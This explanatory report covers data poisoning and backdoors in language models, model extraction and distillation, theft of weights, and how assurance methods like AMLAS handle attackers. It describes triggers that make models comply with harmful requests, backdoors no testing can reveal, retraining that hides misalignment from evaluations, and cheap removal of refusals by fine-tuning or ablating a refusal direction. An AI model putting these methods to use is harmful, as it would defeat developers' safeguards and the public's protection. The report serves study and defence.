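*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The experiments used 72 language models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

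Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which totaled about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An earlier study had assumed 0.1%, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

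A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents. The model learns nothing from clean documents about what should follow the phrase, so adding more of them does little to undo what it learned from the poisoned ones.

An attacker would usually want to cause something worse than gibberish. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues made a partly trained model switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned the data developers later use to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied whenever a request ended with the trigger. This attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

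The experiments undermine the idea that a huge training set protects a model by dilution, but they did not show that 250 web pages can make a finished assistant help with a crime. The harmful compliance came from poisoning the later stage of training, which is harder for outsiders to reach than the web. The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. It is also unknown whether the number of poisoned pages needed stays near 250 for models much larger than 13 billion weights, or for more complicated behaviour.

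### When clean data strengthens a poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which diluting the attacker's data with other data helps the attacker. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the same model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German but never answered other users in German.

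Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the result. The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, the more prominent feature, and the effect disappears when Michael asks about something else. The clean lists show the task without German, so only the name can explain the German.

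A simple regression model makes this precise. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists attributing the German to the task or to the name, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. The share of the behaviour that carries over to Michael's ordinary questions is

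$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

With $a=50$, $c=1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the formula reproduces the pattern but did not predict the numbers. It does explain why unrelated clean data had no effect in this experiment, because adding more of it doesn't change $L$ when $q=0$.

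The effect also occurs in image classifiers. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The resulting classifier read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Ma and colleagues' black and yellow T-shirts probably helped their attack in a similar way, by giving the detector examples without the trigger.

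A developer who tests a supplier's data by training a model on that data alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing in clean examples of the same kind. The evidence so far comes from two small language models and a digit classifier. The researchers made the poison themselves and did not test pre-training. Some poisons also work without clean data in large enough amounts. In a separate stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026).

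### Backdoors that no practical number of queries can reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that it can be impossible for a company that buys a finished model to find a backdoor by testing, however thorough. The attacker is the person who trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to build a classifier for loan applications.

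The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a realistic amount of time. The dishonest firm treats part of each loan application as a message and some insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature. It installs a small program alongside the honest classifier that checks whether the signature is valid and, if so, reverses the classifier's decision. The firm can then tell an applicant which digits to write, for a fee.

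The theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, any training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient test can distinguish from the original by querying the two resulting models. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications that trigger the backdoor cannot produce a new one.

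Suppose a random application has a valid signature with probability $2^{-128}$. An evaluator who sent a billion random queries a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of setting off the backdoor, and the security of the signature scheme means that no practical strategy does much better. A clean result is therefore almost equally likely with and without a backdoor, so it leaves the odds where they were:

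$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean result})}{P(\text{no backdoor}\mid\text{clean result})}\approx\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{no backdoor})}$$

If the bank thought before the test that there was a 1% chance the firm was dishonest, it should think the same afterward. The bank still learns from the test how the classifier treats ordinary applicants.

An evaluator who can read the model's weights may do better, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from inspection. Their second construction withstands even full access to the weights and training data, assuming that certain geometry problems are hard. It applies only to simple networks with one layer of random features, and they leave open whether it extends to networks trained in the usual way.

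The theorem applies less directly to the two example systems. An attacker in the street can't set the last digit of every pixel in a camera image, though error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile. Typed text gives an attacker exact control, but the proof covers classifiers, and an assistant does much more than classify. Nor does the proof cover attackers who only supply training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from data poisoning can probably be detected, because existing statistical methods find traces of them.

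### What has to happen before training

The available defences differ in when somebody has to act:

| Defence | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | During data collection | A known source can still be dishonest |
| Hashes and signatures | When the data is first checked | They do not reveal poison that was already there |
| Filtering | Before training | It misses poison that looks ordinary |
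| Splitting the data and voting | During training | Each model learns from much less data |
| Backdoor detection | After training | It relies on guesses about the trigger |
| Retraining | After training | The backdoor may survive |

Provenance records show where each training item came from, when it was collected and who has changed it since. They are most useful for the pedestrian detector, whose makers may deal with only a few suppliers and can trace a suspicious image to one of them. They are less useful for an assistant, because a record that a page came from a public forum gives little reason to trust the page.

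A hash works like a checksum, except that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If a collection's maintainer publishes the hashes and signs the list, developers can check that they have received the files the maintainer saw. This check stops the attack through expired domains, but it also rejects files with harmless changes, such as pictures a website has resized. It would not have stopped Ma and colleagues' attack, because the boxes were missing from the start.

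Filters flag examples that differ from the rest. According to NIST, they work better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned and worse against stealthy attacks. A filter could probably detect Souly and colleagues' random text, but the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment contain nothing it could detect. The data quality checks called for in safety guidance have the same limitation. Spot checks also work less well on web text than on street images. If other documents were as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of 100,000 documents would have about a 15% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones.

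Some defences provably limit how much poisoned data can change a prediction. In one, developers divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 models detect a pedestrian and 300 do not, an attacker needs at least 200 poisoned examples to tie the vote. But each model is trained on only a thousandth of the data, which rules the method out for a large assistant.

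After training, developers can search for a pattern that reliably produces wrong answers and might be a trigger. Most such methods are designed to find fixed patterns in the inputs to image classifiers, so a trigger based on the spatial relation between two objects would be hard to find. NIST cites a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

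Retraining on clean data weakens some backdoors but leaves others in place. Gu and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining for a different task and cut accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40% of signs from them. Retraining on more clean images might work better. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can modify any network, making it modestly larger, so that further training by the standard method leaves the network unchanged.

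Retraining can also hide a problem from the tests meant to find it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that misbehaved broadly after training on insecure code. After retraining on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it misbehaved in about 0.1% of its answers to eight standard test questions. It still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight when they were asked after a system prompt about coding.

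A safety assessor who receives only a finished model can attempt the last two defences in the table but cannot add the first four. If the developer kept the exact training data, the assessor can still search it for poison, but removing any that is found requires retraining the model. If the developer kept only a list of web addresses, the pages may have changed, and nobody can establish what the model learned from.

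### Few known incidents

Sceptics can point out that real poisoning attacks are hard to find. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of none against a web-scale dataset. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2020) includes poisoning among the attacks reported in practice, but its example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, where the abuse was obvious within a day.

This is good evidence that availability poisoning is rare, since developers would notice their models getting worse. It is weaker evidence that backdoors are rare, because ordinary tests do not find them and an attacker has every reason to keep quiet. Hidden backdoors may still be uncommon, since most criminals probably have better options. A prompt injection works the same day, while someone who poisons a web page has to wait months for a model to train on it, cannot be sure that any developer will use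 the page, and does not know whether the backdoor will survive post-training.

Poisoning the training data makes more sense for a patient attacker, such as a government, or for an insider or contractor who can reach the data directly. If a developer waits for a documented case before keeping records and hashes of its training data, it won't have them for the models already in use.

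## Theft of the model

Model theft gives an attacker a model that does the same job as the original. The attacker can calculate the weights from the model's answers, train a new model on those answers, or copy the weights file. Unlike poisoning, theft leaves the original model unchanged, so the company's assistant still works and earlier test results remain valid.

How closely the copy must match the original depends on what the thief wants. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between accuracy, where the copy does a particular task as well as the original, and fidelity, where it gives the same output on every input. A competitor who wants a good coding assistant needs only accuracy. Someone who plans to practise attacks on the copy before trying them on the original needs fidelity, because the two models have to make the same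 mistakes.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a simple model that turns a few numbers, such as an applicant's income and debts, into a probability, such as the chance that the applicant will repay a loan. It multiplies each of the $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

Anyone who sees the probability can undo the squeezing:

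$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can work out the left side from the model's answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for them if no query repeats information from the others.

An attacker can recover every parameter of a two-input logistic regression model with three queries if the model returns probabilities. Suppose that setting both inputs to zero gives a probability of 26.9%. This is a log-odds of −1, so $\beta=-1$. Setting only the first input to 1 gives 73.1%, a log-odds of +1, so the first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2. Setting only the second input to 1 gives 37.8%, a log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5.

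Tramèr and colleagues trained models on a range of data sets and then extracted them this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each theft would have cost less than 10 cents. The price does not depend on how much training data the owner collected, though collecting it may have taken years.

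An attacker can't directly solve the equations that relate a neural network's weights to its output probabilities, but can adjust the weights of a copy until it reproduces those probabilities. For a small network with 2,225 weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

The obvious defence is to hide the probabilities and return only a verdict. A yes or no gives the attacker at most one bit of information, whereas a probability with many decimal places gives dozens. Tramèr and colleagues still extracted copies that matched the original more than 99% of the time, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. This defence therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. If a model can be copied with a few dozen queries, a hundredfold increase is still only a few thousand.

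A copy can also expose the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a close copy of a face recognition model that had 412,160 weights and was trained on photographs of 40 people. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 faces. Reconstructing them directly from the original would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### One layer of a production language model

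These methods do not work on the models behind commercial assistants. Those models are far larger, their internal arithmetic is more complicated, and an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount as they could a number. Carlini and colleagues found a way to recover only the last layer.

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next one, it condenses the text so far, $p$, into a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g(p)$, and multiplies that list by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token it knows:

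$$z=W\,g(p)$$

The number $h$, called the model's width, is typically in the thousands, while the number of tokens may be around 100,000. The lists of scores therefore vary in far fewer independent directions than there are tokens. Suppose a model had two internal numbers and three tokens. Each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. An attacker who plotted enough of them would see the plane and conclude that the width was two. The same reasoning works in higher dimensions. The researchers collected lists of scores for random prompts from Pythia 1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048. After 2,048 lists, further ones added no new directions.

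The calculation also reveals where the plane lies, which determines $W$ except for the model's choice of coordinates. More queries cannot settle that choice, because for any invertible matrix $G$, a model with the layer $WG$ and internal numbers $G^{-1}g(p)$ would give identical scores.

No company returned all the scores, so the attackers had to piece them together. OpenAI's interface reported the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let developers add a bias to the scores of tokens they wanted to encourage. The attackers gave four tokens the same large bias $B$, which lifted them into the top five beside the token $R$ that would normally come first. If $y$ is the reported logarithm, then

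$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B$$

Each query thus reveals four scores relative to that of $R$, and a full list for a model with 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
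| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, and they deleted the data from the attack.

All the other layers stayed secret, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach them. In the smallest version of LLaMA, a public model with 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the last layer holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model's total. The researchers knew of no immediate practical use for what they had taken. Their result matters mainly because it refuted the assumption that selling access to a large model reveals nothing exact about it.

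OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Just refusing requests that combine biases with reported probabilities would make it about ten times as expensive. Developers had legitimate uses for both features, so each restriction makes the interfaces less useful to them.

### Training a copy on the answers

A company can hide its model's scores, but it can't hide the answers, because they are what it sells. In distillation, somebody collects a model's answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The formula is the ordinary one for training, with the original's answer $f_\theta(x_i)$ in place of a label written by a person:

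$$\hat\varphi=\arg\min_\varphi\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(g_\varphi(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The new model $g_\varphi$ can have a completely different design and may be cheap to train. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that search engines can compare. The answers needed to imitate a model from OpenAI cost about $88, and those for one from Cohere cost about $68. Cohere's model was easier to imitate, probably because the copy started from a public model of the same family.

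Distillation is legitimate when a company applies it to its own models, and many do so to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to somebody else's. In February 2026 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in a memo to a US congressional committee. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models in this way, in breach of its terms of service:

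| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, so most accounts would not have stood out by volume. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical requests. It used internet addresses and other technical records to attribute the campaigns to the three companies, and some of these records matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model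 during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

The announcement includes no reply from any of the three companies. Its evidence is detailed enough to make organised copying plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the records belong to Anthropic and its partners. The announcement also doesn't measure how much the accused companies' models improved as a result. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for US export controls on chips, which would hold back these competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusations in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard practice.

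Anthropic argues that distilling a model endangers the public as well as causing a commercial loss, because the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This argument has some merit. A model trained on millions of answers about code learns to write code, but those answers include few refusals, so it has little chance to learn when to refuse. However, if Claude refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the copy cannot learn how from Claude's answers. The copy gains general skill, and whether it has safeguards depends on its developer.

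### Copying the file

Copying the weights gives a thief an exact replica of the whole model at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, reports at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

According to RAND, stealing a model is attractive because running one costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running such a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a billion tokens for about $5,000. The thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

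The weights of a leading model are easier to guard, mainly because they take up terabytes. If a company limited the traffic leaving a server to one megabyte a second, copying each terabyte through that server would take almost 12 days, giving the company time to notice. A pedestrian detector lacks this protection. Its file may be only a few dozen megabytes, and a thief can buy the car that contains it.

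RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. They include exploiting known software flaws that nobody has patched, stealing passwords, tampering with a supplier's product, entering a building, and bribing or threatening staff. For most of them, RAND found real attacks on other computer systems. It then defined five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

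| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Rough size of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
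| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This is close to the 1993 proposal by Littlewood and colleagues to measure security by the effort an attacker must spend. However, the figures come from expert judgement rather than counts of breaches, and RAND reports that its experts sometimes disagreed significantly.

Higher levels also require the company to restrict its own work. At level 3, for instance, employees use the weights through interfaces that resist copying, since most need only the model's answers. Level 5 could not be achieved in 2024. According to SecurityWeek, RAND doubted that current methods could secure future models complex enough to need an internet connection.

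### How a copy can cause harm that the original would not

Under Bloomfield and colleagues' definitions, stolen weights are purely a security problem until somebody uses them. Whether they then become a safety problem depends on what kept the original model from doing harm.

Some of the protection against misuse is outside the model's weights. The company that runs an assistant filters requests, watches for suspicious use and closes accounts. It retrains the model when somebody finds a dangerous flaw, and it can withdraw the model, as Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day. All of this happens on the company's servers, so none of it applies to a stolen copy. RAND therefore expects a thief to be able to abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring".

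Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested, so filters might not stop a determined criminal with an ordinary account from doing as well as one with a stolen copy. Theft still removes the protection that monitoring provides. A customer who tries a thousand jailbreaks may lose the account or attract an investigation, but nobody will see a thief's attempts on a stolen copy.

Other protection is in the weights, because developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests. A stolen copy will also refuse at first, but its new owner can undo this training cheaply. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to train Meta's published model on examples of compliance (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). The model then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests, and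 its general abilities barely suffered.

Further training may not even be necessary. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared a model's internal numbers when it read harmful requests and when it read harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\hat r$, with length 1, that is largely responsible for refusals. Someone with the weights can remove that direction from every matrix $W$ whose output feeds into those internal numbers:

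$$W' = W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

No layer can then write anything along $\hat r$, and the model mostly stops refusing. The method worked on 13 published models with up to 72 billion weights.

Both results concern refusals, which leave the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from the pre-training data. The resulting models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, though they could use the information when it was in the prompt. Developers can therefore make a stolen copy less dangerous in advance, at least for narrow subjects. It is much harder to see how they could remove skills like programming, which criminals and ordinary customers both want.

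A stolen copy can also help someone attack the original. This is the main danger for the pedestrian detector, because a copy of a detector harms nobody by itself. Wang and colleagues had to design their stickers against publicly available detectors, and most of the attacks failed on commercial cars. With the car's own weights, they could have calculated gradients directly and tested thousands of patterns on a computer before printing one.

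Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from having the weights. Adversarial images built against their ordinary network fooled it more than twice as often as images built against a different network. Having the weights gave no advantage against the network trained on adversarial images. But the experiment used only a one-step attack, and a more careful attacker would probably gain more. An attacker who steals the weights still faces the practical difficulties of distance, angle and light.

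### Stolen models and published ones

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone do everything a thief could do with a stolen copy. Lermen, Arditi and their colleagues broke no law, because they worked on models whose developers had released the weights. If the loss of filters, monitoring and refusals were enough to make a theft dangerous, every release of weights would be dangerous too.

Supporters of open release point out that outside researchers can examine the weights, and that much of what is known about attacks and defences comes from models researchers could download. Hospitals and small companies can run a model on their own computers without sending private data to a supplier. Customers who hold a copy also avoid the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic, that a vendor could alter or withdraw the model. Theft brings few of these benefits, because a thief has good reasons to keep the copy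 secret.

A stolen copy adds danger only if it can do something harmful that published models can't do and that the company's controls would stop an ordinary customer from doing. A stolen copy of an old or weak model may add no danger. RAND similarly sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public, and thinks developers should decide whether to publish based on whether the risks justify controlling access.

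Theft is most dangerous when the developer considers the model acceptable only with controls in place. A company that plans to publish its weights has to judge the model on the assumption that somebody will remove the refusals. If a company instead keeps the weights private, it can offer a more capable model and rely on filters and monitoring, but any argument that the model is safe then also depends on nobody copying the weights. Thieves have less reason to steal the model as published models catch up with it, so the weights may only need protection for a few years. Those years could matter a great deal if the model is dangerous enough, because nobody can recall a leaked copy.

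### What developers have promised

Several developers have published policies that tie a model's security to what it can do. For example, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level 2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate that research.

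Anthropic has its own scale of security standards. The standard it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Except for its exclusion of those insiders, it was close to RAND's level 3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also requires stronger security for more capable models but defines its own standards.

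None of these policies promised level 5. On Google's scale, a model that helps with weapons needs protection only against individual professionals, although a foreign government might want it badly. A company can argue that stricter security would slow its work and achieve little if competitors with similar models did not follow. This is a reasonable argument about how much security one company can practically adopt, but it does not make the weights any harder for a state to steal.

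A promise is not evidence that the company has kept it, and outsiders have published little about actual security at these companies, partly because the details would help attackers. In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, on the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. RAND thinks most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at the lower levels. This is an informed guess about common practice, not the result of an inspection, and it leaves open whether developers meet the higher levels.

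### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly installing a recording device at the company. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had "no indications" so far that this person had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain how the engineer might have intended to use any recordings.

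On 26 October the security company Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. As Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that allows outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said that Cathedral never reached model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's responses.

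The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Cathedral sells AI-driven cyber tools to the US military and had recently raised $160 million (Constantin, 2026, *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*). Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect.

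According to the Washington Post, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

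No one has reported that weights left either company. The failed attempt on Anthropic's software is mildly reassuring, though the account of it is Anthropic's and the attempt lasted only days, while RAND allows its stronger attackers months or years. Statements like OpenAI's are also limited, because a company whose weights have been copied still has them and can learn of the theft only from its records or from the copy turning up elsewhere.

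Both incidents involved information other than model weights. A recorder in a conference room picks up conversations, and Cathedral's agents reached messages about Anthropic's advanced models. RAND considers such know-how harder to protect than weights because it is scattered across documents, code and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Limits on outgoing traffic slow the copying of terabytes of weights, but they don't stop someone from repeating what they overheard.

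## What assurance methods, standards and laws ask about attackers

Whether a team has a duty to look for adversarial inputs, data poisoning and model theft depends on the assurance method it follows, the standards its industry uses and the law where it sells the product. For the pedestrian detector, an obvious method is AMLAS, which Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) gave a newer account in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

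AMLAS divides the work into six stages, which start with deciding what the model has to do and end with installing it in the finished system. At the end of each stage, engineers write part of a safety case by filling in the blanks in a standard argument. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and was not designed for language models.

### AMLAS stage by stage

In the first stage, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the model has to meet, whatever technology they use to build it. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a sign detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the car is within 80 metres of it, and may report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames. The safety case then states the assumption that the people who analysed the whole system gave the model the right requirements. If their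 analysis left out attackers, the later stages will probably leave them out too, and the safety case can still be complete by its own rules.

In the second stage, engineers translate these requirements into quantities they can measure on the model. Hawkins and colleagues include security requirements at this stage only if they are relevant to the safety of the model's output. A printed pattern and a backdoor can both make a detector miss people, so a requirement to withstand either would qualify. It is less clear whether a requirement to prevent theft of the model would qualify, because theft leaves the original model's output unchanged, but a thief can use the copy to design a better pattern.

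The requirements must always cover robustness, which Hawkins and colleagues define as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. They say the differences can come from the environment, such as a flooded road, or from the system itself, such as a failing sensor. Attackers could count as part of the environment, but nothing in the definition prompts an engineer to think of them.

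The robustness requirement in the 2025 example lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. The detector's average precision must stay at 0.90 or above across all 1,728 combinations. A sticker on a stop sign could count as damage or obstruction. But a tester looking for "minor damage" will probably use ordinary scratches and graffiti, whereas an attacker computes the arrangement of stickers that works best against the model.

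Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to weigh errors by how dangerous they are. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, and it is the error an attacker would choose.

The third stage concerns data, which should have four properties:

- Relevance: the data match the place and equipment in which the model will work. A detector for British roads should learn from British signs.
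- Completeness: the data cover the conditions the model will meet.
- Accuracy: the labels and measurements are right.
- Balance: no important group is too scarce. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men.

Of the checks in AMLAS, those for accuracy are the most likely to catch poisoned data. AMLAS suggests, for example, having experts review samples and requiring several people to agree on a label. A reviewer could have found the missing boxes in Ma and colleagues' T-shirt attack this way. Clean-label poisoning would pass these checks because its labels are correct.

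Completeness checks help much less. In one example, engineers sort images by 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, then look for gaps among the 16,856 combinations. A poisoner adds images, which creates no gap. The list of conditions also omits the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

AMLAS requires a separate set of verification data that the developers never see, so that they cannot tune the model to pass the final test. This protects against poisoning only if the two sets also come from different suppliers. Suppose one dishonest contractor labels both sets and leaves out the boxes around people wearing a certain T-shirt. If the model learns to miss these pedestrians, the final test will count each miss as correct.

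In the fourth stage, developers train the model and log their decisions, including the software they used. Paterson and colleagues' imagined team saves effort by starting from a network built for an autonomous truck, and logs that it chose this network because the truck encountered similar driving scenes. A team worried about backdoors would also need to know who trained the truck's network and on what data, because the backdoor that Gu and colleagues put in a road sign classifier survived retraining for a different task.

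Verification, the fifth stage, comes closest to thinking like an attacker. Hawkins and colleagues want test data that push the model until it fails, and Paterson and colleagues want testers to gather them with an "adversarial mindset". But the tests must stay realistic and within the system's intended use. Their example, an obscured sign in fog and poor light, is hard for any detector, and nobody searches for the particular input that defeats the one being tested.

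Engineers can also use formal verification, which includes proofs of certified robustness. Hawkins and colleagues consider a guarantee against changes of up to 0.06 per pixel of little use by itself, because it provides almost no information about how the model performs in rain. They are right about rain, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers are limited to faint changes, which suggests that the proof is of limited use for security too.

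Paterson and colleagues instead propose adding simulated fog until the detector's precision drops below 0.90. In their illustration this happens at a fog level of 0.5, so the detector passes if fog on its roads never gets that thick. The argument is sound for fog because engineers can use weather records to get a reasonable idea of the worst conditions the detector will meet, but they have no comparable records for an attacker who prints images to fool the detector.

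In the sixth stage, which covers installation and use, the 2021 guidance lists "adversarial behaviours" among the causes of erroneous inputs, along with noise and the complexity of the surroundings. Engineers have to log such inputs and design the system to remain acceptably safe when they occur. The guidance's examples of such design are ignoring a pedestrian's disappearance if it lasts only a few frames and using the majority result from several frames. These methods help with brief, scattered errors, but not when a patterned coat fools the detector in every frame.

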